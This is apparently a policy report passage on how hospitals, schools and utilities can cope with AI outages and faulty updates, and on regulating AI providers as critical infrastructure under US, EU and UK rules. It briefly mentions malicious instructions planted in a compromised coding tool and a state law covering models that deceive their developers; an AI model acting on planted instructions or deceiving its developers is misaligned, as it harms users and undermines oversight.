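The value of *β* is also uncertain. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist for industrial safety equipment that gives 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves, and an older one that gives up to 30% for the worst designs. AI providers differ from this equipment, so the 10% here is only an illustration. But engineers look for features such as the same hardware, software, procedures or location, and these also apply to AI services.

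The calculation also assumes that the hospital can switch instantly and that the second provider has enough capacity to serve it. If the first provider has 50 outages a year and staff take ten minutes to switch each time, the hospital loses another eight hours, which is more than it loses to shared causes in the main example.

Neither provider is any use if the hospital's own internet connection fails. *Contingency Planning* (2024), a US government guide to keeping patient records available, advises large hospitals to have two internet cables in different trenches. It suggests that small clinics have at least a mobile connection as a backup. These precautions would also protect their access to AI.

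### Preparing for wrong answers

An organisation needs to control when its AI changes. One faulty update can disrupt many organisations at once, as an update to CrowdStrike's security software did in July 2024. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services, though most were either not clinical or impossible to classify.

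AI providers often let software developers choose a particular version of a model and keep using it until the provider retires it. This helps a laboratory in the middle of a study, or a hospital that has tested one version's dose suggestions. People who use an ordinary chatbot usually have less control over which version they get.

Keeping the same version of an AI model means keeping its faults after the provider corrects them in a newer one. It also doesn't prevent faults in the computers that run the model, like the bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025. An organisation therefore needs a safe way to move to new versions.

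A hospital can start by testing the new version of the AI on its own past cases, including rare ones such as patients with kidney disease. Suppose it tries 300 cases and finds no dangerous errors. If the true rate of such errors were 1%, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The test is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

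Because tests miss rare errors, the hospital could try the new version in one department first and keep the old version available. It could also ask the model a fixed set of questions with known answers every day to catch unannounced changes. Shelby recommends checks like these but concedes that monitoring is much harder when a company can access a model only through the provider's interface.

### Limiting what AI can do to equipment

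In a power station or waterworks, a wrong AI output can damage machinery or injure people. CISA advises operators to test AI away from working equipment first and to limit how much it can control equipment without a person involved. It considers large language models too unreliable for some jobs and says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these facilities. Operators should also define when they will return to conventional automation or manual control.

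Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for restricting an AI's authority and connections to limit the damage its mistakes can do. For example, a utility might let AI raise a power line's limit from 1,000 to 1,150 megawatts on a cold, windy day. Separate software could reject any higher limit, check the line's temperature with a sensor, and return the limit to 1,000 if the AI stopped responding. The utility would need enough reserve power to meet demand at the lower limit.

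CISA prefers systems in which the control network sends data out to the AI, with no permanent connection back in. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI to reach the pumps or switches. It works well for AI that gives advice, but AI that adjusts equipment directly needs some way to send commands.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than these limits, because people tend to accept an AI's mistakes. CISA recommends keeping people involved but warns that problems can escalate before they notice. It suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. An operator who looks only at the AI's explanation has no independent evidence that the AI is right.

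The guidance is voluntary and lets each operator set its own thresholds. A utility could follow all of it and still choose a threshold so lenient that the AI never reaches it.

### What hospitals have learned from losing their records

Hospitals have far more experience of losing electronic patient records than of losing AI. *Contingency Planning* recommends that they:

- keep enough paper forms in each patient area for at least eight hours;
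- maintain a copy of the records that staff can read and print but not change, and update it at least hourly if possible;
- hold an unannounced drill at least once a year;
- have a way to reach staff that doesn't use the same computers;
- enter the information from the paper forms into the system afterwards.

These procedures can work well in easy conditions. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute shutdown at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff used a temporary system to issue 22 orders for medicines and tests, which took an average of less than 19 minutes each to complete. But the shutdown began at 2 a.m., and every department had time to prepare.

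An unplanned outage is a harder test. In *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care*, Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) describe how a London intensive care unit went eight hours without its computer system. The unit's plan let staff switch to paper and continue treating patients. But the network was failing only in places and the hospital had no general plan, so the hospital took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault. A hospital that loses an AI tool could have the same difficulty finding the cause.

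Many hospitals seem to follow their outage procedures badly. In 46% of 76 reports of safety problems during record outages, procedures were missing or staff didn't follow them. Staff carried out procedures successfully in only 28%. Almost half of the reports involved laboratory orders or results. Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so the figures probably make the procedures look worse than they are.

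Long outages can be deadly. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on healthcare organisations. One found that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% while systems were down. The attacks also disabled telephones, laboratories and patient monitors, so this figure doesn't estimate the effect of losing AI alone. But some of the harm came from losing information that staff no longer kept anywhere else. For example, some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

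A hospital can avoid that problem by storing its AI's output outside the AI system. Yesterday's risk scores, approved letter templates and a printed table of drug interactions could serve the same purpose as a read-only record. A utility could keep its latest demand forecast in the same way. These copies soon go out of date, but they give staff somewhere to start.

### Practising without AI

Paper forms don't help people who have never used them. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* summarises a survey of trainee surgeons after a cyberattack on a trauma centre. Trainees who were good with digital systems struggled with manual work, and senior surgeons had to teach them during the crisis. Staff who rely on AI could struggle in the same way if they lost it. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control",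 and would test whether people can still do the work.

Regular tests also find faults that nobody would otherwise notice, such as an expired password for the second provider. If a hidden fault occurs at a random time between two tests, it has existed for half the interval on average when a test finds it. For rare faults, the chance that the fallback is broken when someone needs it is therefore approximately:

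*λτ / 2*

Here *λ* is the number of hidden faults per year and *τ* is the time between tests in years. If a fallback develops a hidden fault once every five years, yearly tests leave about a 10% chance that it won't work in an emergency. Monthly tests reduce the chance to less than 1%.

Institutions can practise losing their AI without putting anyone at risk. A clinic could write its notes without AI for one afternoon a month, and a teacher could run one lesson of a chatbot-based course without the chatbot. A laboratory could repeat part of an analysis with an open-weight model. Grid planners could prepare a schedule from the older forecast while keeping the usual one available. A hospital should be more careful with its ward warnings, and have nurses calculate the simpler scores while the AI keeps running.

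These exercises also measure dependence directly. If the clinic counts its letters on afternoons with and without AI, it can calculate the difference instead of guessing. In one afternoon, the clinic could discover that only one person knows where the templates are, but it can't learn what a month without AI would be like, when staff would be more tired but also more practised.

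## Should governments regulate AI providers as critical infrastructure?

Governments have good reason to oversee the few AI companies that essential services couldn't quickly replace. A hospital can practise working without AI, but it can't make a provider explain an outage or reveal which data centres it uses, as a government can. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already oversee cloud companies on this principle. The case for declaring the whole AI industry critical infrastructure, as one American advocacy group proposes, is weaker because there is little evidence that losing the industry would do the severe damage that the legal definition requires.

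### What designation would change in the United States

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and healthcare. Each has a lead agency that works with companies to share information about threats and plan for emergencies. AI isn't one of the 16, although many cloud and software companies belong to the information technology sector.

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in charge (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026). The lead agency would identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage and work with them on security standards. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the industry and share what they could. The government would also include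 AI in a national risk plan that it updates every two years, and could use emergency powers to secure chip supplies or speed up building permits.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure creates few binding duties by itself. Water has long been designated, but when the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water utilities, several states and industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. The power grid has mandatory reliability standards because Congress passed a separate law in 2005. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore also asks Congress to have CISA audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards.

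The group does expect designation to bring one duty, which is to report incidents under the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. But that law covers cyber incidents, so it would probably not apply to a mistake in a provider's own network settings, such as the routing error that interrupted ChatGPT in September 2026.

### Does AI meet the criteria?

CISA has proposed four criteria for recognising a new sector, and AI meets some of them better than others.

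A sector must consist of systems that provide common functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI, including model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the services that deliver models to users. This definition clearly enough includes a company like Anthropic, but it also includes power and communications equipment built for AI data centres, which other agencies already oversee. It would also be odd to treat a hospital's own warning system as part of the AI industry just because it uses machine learning.

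Disruption must also have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The case is weakest here. Much of the group's evidence concerns use, such as how many federal employees open AI applications each week, which is a poor guide to dependence. Three major chatbots failed at the same time in September without any reported deaths or injuries. In medicine and energy, the AI systems whose loss could plausibly kill someone are mostly specialised models that don't rely on a chatbot company.

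The military evidence is stronger, because the US armed forces have used AI for targeting in an active war, though outsiders can't tell how well they would manage without it. The group also worries about attacks that leave an AI system running but make it do damage. The compromised version of Amazon's coding tool had 964,000 installations, and according to the group, the malicious instructions failed only because they contained a syntax error. A similar attack without the error could have been very destructive.

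One criterion is that existing rules manage the risk poorly, and AI meets it fairly well. American regulators supervise medical devices, banks and power grids, but none is responsible for finding out how many hospitals, banks and utilities rely on the same model. Nobody outside the companies could establish whether September's outages had a common cause.

Finally, the sector must benefit from coordination. AI probably would, since a provider that discovers a dangerous fault needs a quick way to warn hospitals that use its model through someone else's app. But companies and agencies can share warnings without a formal designation, so this criterion is a stronger argument for coordination than for making AI a seventeenth sector.

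### Two failed bids

The US government has already declined to add two other industries to the list. In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission, recommended designating space systems, arguing that adversaries had attacked them and that other sectors depended on them. CISA had also proposed evaluating the bioeconomy, the industries that work with biological materials. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one didn't make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough.

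Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because it has no regulator adequate for its risks and faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. This answers the objection to the bioeconomy reasonably well, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to space, because AI is also spread across many sectors. If a hospital, a bank and a utility all use the same model, their regulators could each set rules for it. Those rules might overlap or conflict, and no regulator would see how the model is used across all three sectors.

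Choosing a lead agency would also be difficult. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy. CISA, a cybersecurity agency, knows a lot about cyberattacks but isn't an obvious choice to judge whether a model gives good advice about drugs such as warfarin.

Designation could bring the industry public money and faster permits without requiring much in return. Brennan and colleagues suspect that AI companies want to be seen as infrastructure partly for this reason. Congress could make any special help conditional on duties such as reporting outages.

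### What Washington has done instead

By early December 2026, federal action on AI had mostly concerned cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, and much less what happens when a service stops. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order bars using this system to require licences. In July, the White House created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for security flaws that AI has discovered. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

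Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules:

- The **American AI Security Act**, introduced on 10 November, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model, and possibly 30 more.
- The **AI Kill Switch Act**, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down.
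- The **AI Cyber Defense Act**, introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute develop voluntary standards with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

A shutdown requirement could make preparation more urgent. A model that its developer can switch off quickly is safer in one way, but hospitals that rely on it would need a backup if it were switched off.

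Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on advanced models, but warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Congress also has its own version of the lead-agency problem. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

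### How finance reaches the supplier

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European financial regulators can designate individual technology suppliers as critical without having to decide whether a whole industry is. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the main criteria: how important the supplier is to the financial system, whether essential activities rely on it, and whether customers have suitable alternatives. These criteria come close to measuring dependence because they cover the availability of substitutes, not just the number of customers.

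A designated supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the supplier. That threat is least credible for the suppliers that banks depend on most, because cutting one off could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

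The UK's version allows the Treasury to designate "critical third parties", which the Bank of England and two other financial regulators then oversee. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). During an incident, they must also communicate promptly with the firms that rely on them, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The same information would help a hospital decide whether to wait for its AI to recover or switch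 to another provider.

Neither the EU nor the UK has designated a dedicated AI developer as a critical supplier. The EU named 19 suppliers in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among them. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the UK added five companies in November 2026, and that none of the nine now on its list is a dedicated AI developer. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but UK oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026) reports that the government expects the list to stay short.

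This will probably change. Marc Andries, who helps run oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining, though he gave no timetable. The same article, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, reports that an official at Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later". In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI companies as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

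### What the finance rules achieve

It is too early to tell whether overseeing suppliers prevents disruption. Google Cloud and Microsoft had been under EU oversight for about a year when outages at both hit financial firms in October and November 2026. Microsoft's lasted 24 hours. These outages don't show that the rules have failed, since nobody knows how many others they prevented. Most of the designated companies are American, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators have over them.

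The clearest benefit of regulation so far is information about failures. Financial firms in the EU must report major technology incidents, and they reported 3,383 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). About 29% (roughly 980) came from failures at outside suppliers, while only about 10% involved cybersecurity. Two thirds caused little or no disruption. A reporting rule limited to cyberattacks would therefore probably miss most of the important failures. No comparable count exists for AI failures in hospitals or schools.

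Regulators can also influence AI companies through their customers. EU law already requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to cover incident notices, recovery plans, inspections, subcontractors and the right to leave. In July 2026, EU supervisors explained how they expect banks to handle risks from advanced AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) notes that their statement puts no new legal duties on AI companies, but that banks will pass the demands on to those companies. A single bank might struggle to get such terms from OpenAI, but OpenAI has to agree or lose the market when every bank in Europe has to ask for them.

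### Why don't hospitals and schools have this?

Banks owe each other money, so one failure can quickly spread to others, and governments learned in 2008 how expensive that can be. Financial regulators therefore look for threats to the whole system, while health regulators mostly license individual hospitals and approve individual products. A health regulator may know whether a scan-reading program is accurate but not how many hospitals would struggle if its maker closed.

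Some rules do cover suppliers of health technology. A US data protection law requires American companies that handle patient records for a hospital to have plans for backing up data and working through an emergency. But it may not cover a tool that never receives patient records, and Mount Sinai set up its link to OpenEvidence so that no records are shared. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would come much closer to the finance model by letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as healthcare and energy.

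Schools have less need for critical infrastructure regulation because a disrupted course can usually recover. Thousands of small school authorities also couldn't do the paperwork that banks do. An education ministry could get most of the benefit by writing standard contract terms, such as a year's notice before a provider withdraws a model and a way to export custom chatbots.

Rules that apply only to the hospital or school would miss much of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that customers may never learn of those weaknesses. It proposes keeping the customer mainly responsible but giving developers, and the companies between them and the customer, duties that match what each knows and controls.

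### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force, but it deals mainly with whether AI is safe and fair, and much less with whether people can manage without it. Shelby calls the first concern trustworthiness and the second resilience. An AI system can be accurate, well documented and properly supervised, and still leave a bank unable to function when it stops working.

The Act's strictest rules for particular uses apply to "high-risk" AI. This category includes safety components in the supply of electricity and water, programs that mark exams or decide who gets into a university, and systems that prioritise emergency patients. It also covers AI in many medical devices, but normally not a chatbot that explains fractions. Companies must manage the risks of high-risk systems, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system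 robust but doesn't require customers to have another way of working if the system fails.

Hospitals and schools will have to wait for these protections. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. In July, the change still needed formal adoption, according to Shelby.

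Separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model may qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this threshold may miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while catching enormous models that few people use. For example, it could miss a small forecasting model that ten grid operators couldn't do without.

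The Commission can also consider other evidence, including how many businesses use a model. But Hacker and colleagues argue that the legal definition still ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. As they read it, a model could lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if its users and dangers stayed the same. That would be a particular problem for hospitals, which may keep an older version because they have tested it.

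The threshold does have the advantage that a developer can count arithmetic steps before releasing a model, whereas nobody can measure dependence until people depend on the model. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may need simple cut-offs, but would keep them separate from the definition of risk. Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models to examine before release, and criteria like DORA's to decide which ones need extra protection later.

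An industry code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It doesn't name the sudden loss of a model that thousands of hospitals use.

### Would anyone have to report an outage?

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

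An ordinary outage wouldn't count as an incident under California's law, even if it led to a patient's death. The law covers only injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrollable model, harm from a narrowly defined catastrophe, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. New York's law follows California's closely, so it probably excludes ordinary outages too. Audits in Illinois could reveal weak safety practices, but they will presumably examine developers' plans for catastrophic risks rather than how long a hospital could manage without a model.

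The table compares the rules for a hypothetical three-hour outage caused by a provider's own mistake.

| Rules | Who reports | Would the outage count? |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber incident law, if AI became a sector | AI companies | Probably not |
| California | AI developers | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Only if it led to death, serious injury or similar harm |
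| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Yes, if it disrupted a critical service badly enough |
| UK critical third parties | Designated suppliers | Yes, if it was a major incident in a systemic service, but no AI developer is on the list |

A law requiring the largest providers to publish the cause and length of every serious outage would be an inexpensive improvement. OpenAI already does this for some of its failures. Providers should also have to tell a regulator which cloud companies and data centres they rely on, so that the regulator could warn a hospital if its main and backup providers relied on the same data centre. The regulator should keep this information confidential because publishing the locations would help attackers.

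### Public computers, domestic models and competition

Governments can also reduce dependence on the leading providers by supplying alternatives. A public computing centre could run an open-weight model for hospitals and utilities during a long outage, but it couldn't serve everybody and would have to reserve its capacity for the most urgent uses. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia AI chips, while Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents, had about 200,000 at around that time. A public centre would also have to rehearse for outages, and researchers who normally used its computers would have to give them up at short notice. If it used Nvidia chips, it would still depend on Nvidia.

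Domestic models mainly protect a country against decisions made abroad. This is a realistic concern because, as Lau and colleagues describe, the US government temporarily put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in mid-2026. Switzerland has gone further than most countries by training its own open-weight model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. But if a domestic model is weaker, its users get worse answers every day in exchange for protection against a rare event. Estonia faced this choice when Mistral's chatbot wasn't ready for its schools. A country may do better to use the best available model and keep a domestic or open-weight one as a fallback. Requiring every hospital to use the same national model would still leave a single point of failure.

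Competition policy could make it easier to leave a provider. In March 2026, Britain's competition regulator was considering whether to give Microsoft and Amazon Web Services a special status that would let it impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals. In a survey for a cloud industry group, 71% of UK cloud providers said action was urgent, though many of them compete with those two companies and would benefit from it. More competition would help more with prices, withdrawn access and lock-in than with shared mistakes, since models from different companies often get the same questions wrong.

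Regulation can also reduce competition. Suppose the tests, audits and reports required of a designated provider cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. The smaller company might sell itself to a larger rival or stay out of healthcare. Some companies may leave a market, as OpenEvidence did when it withdrew from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory uncertainty.

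Designation could also become a mark of quality. If banks and hospitals thought supervised providers were safer, they would have one more reason to choose the largest companies. This may be part of why AI companies are interested in joining the EU's scheme. The UK's rules forbid suppliers from suggesting that designation is a regulator's endorsement, but customers may draw that conclusion anyway.

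Regulators can limit these effects by applying the expensive duties only to providers that many essential services couldn't replace in time. A small company would then face those duties only after hospitals had come to rely on it. A provider could eventually be released from them by making its customers' data and instructions easy to move to a competitor, since it would then be easier to replace.
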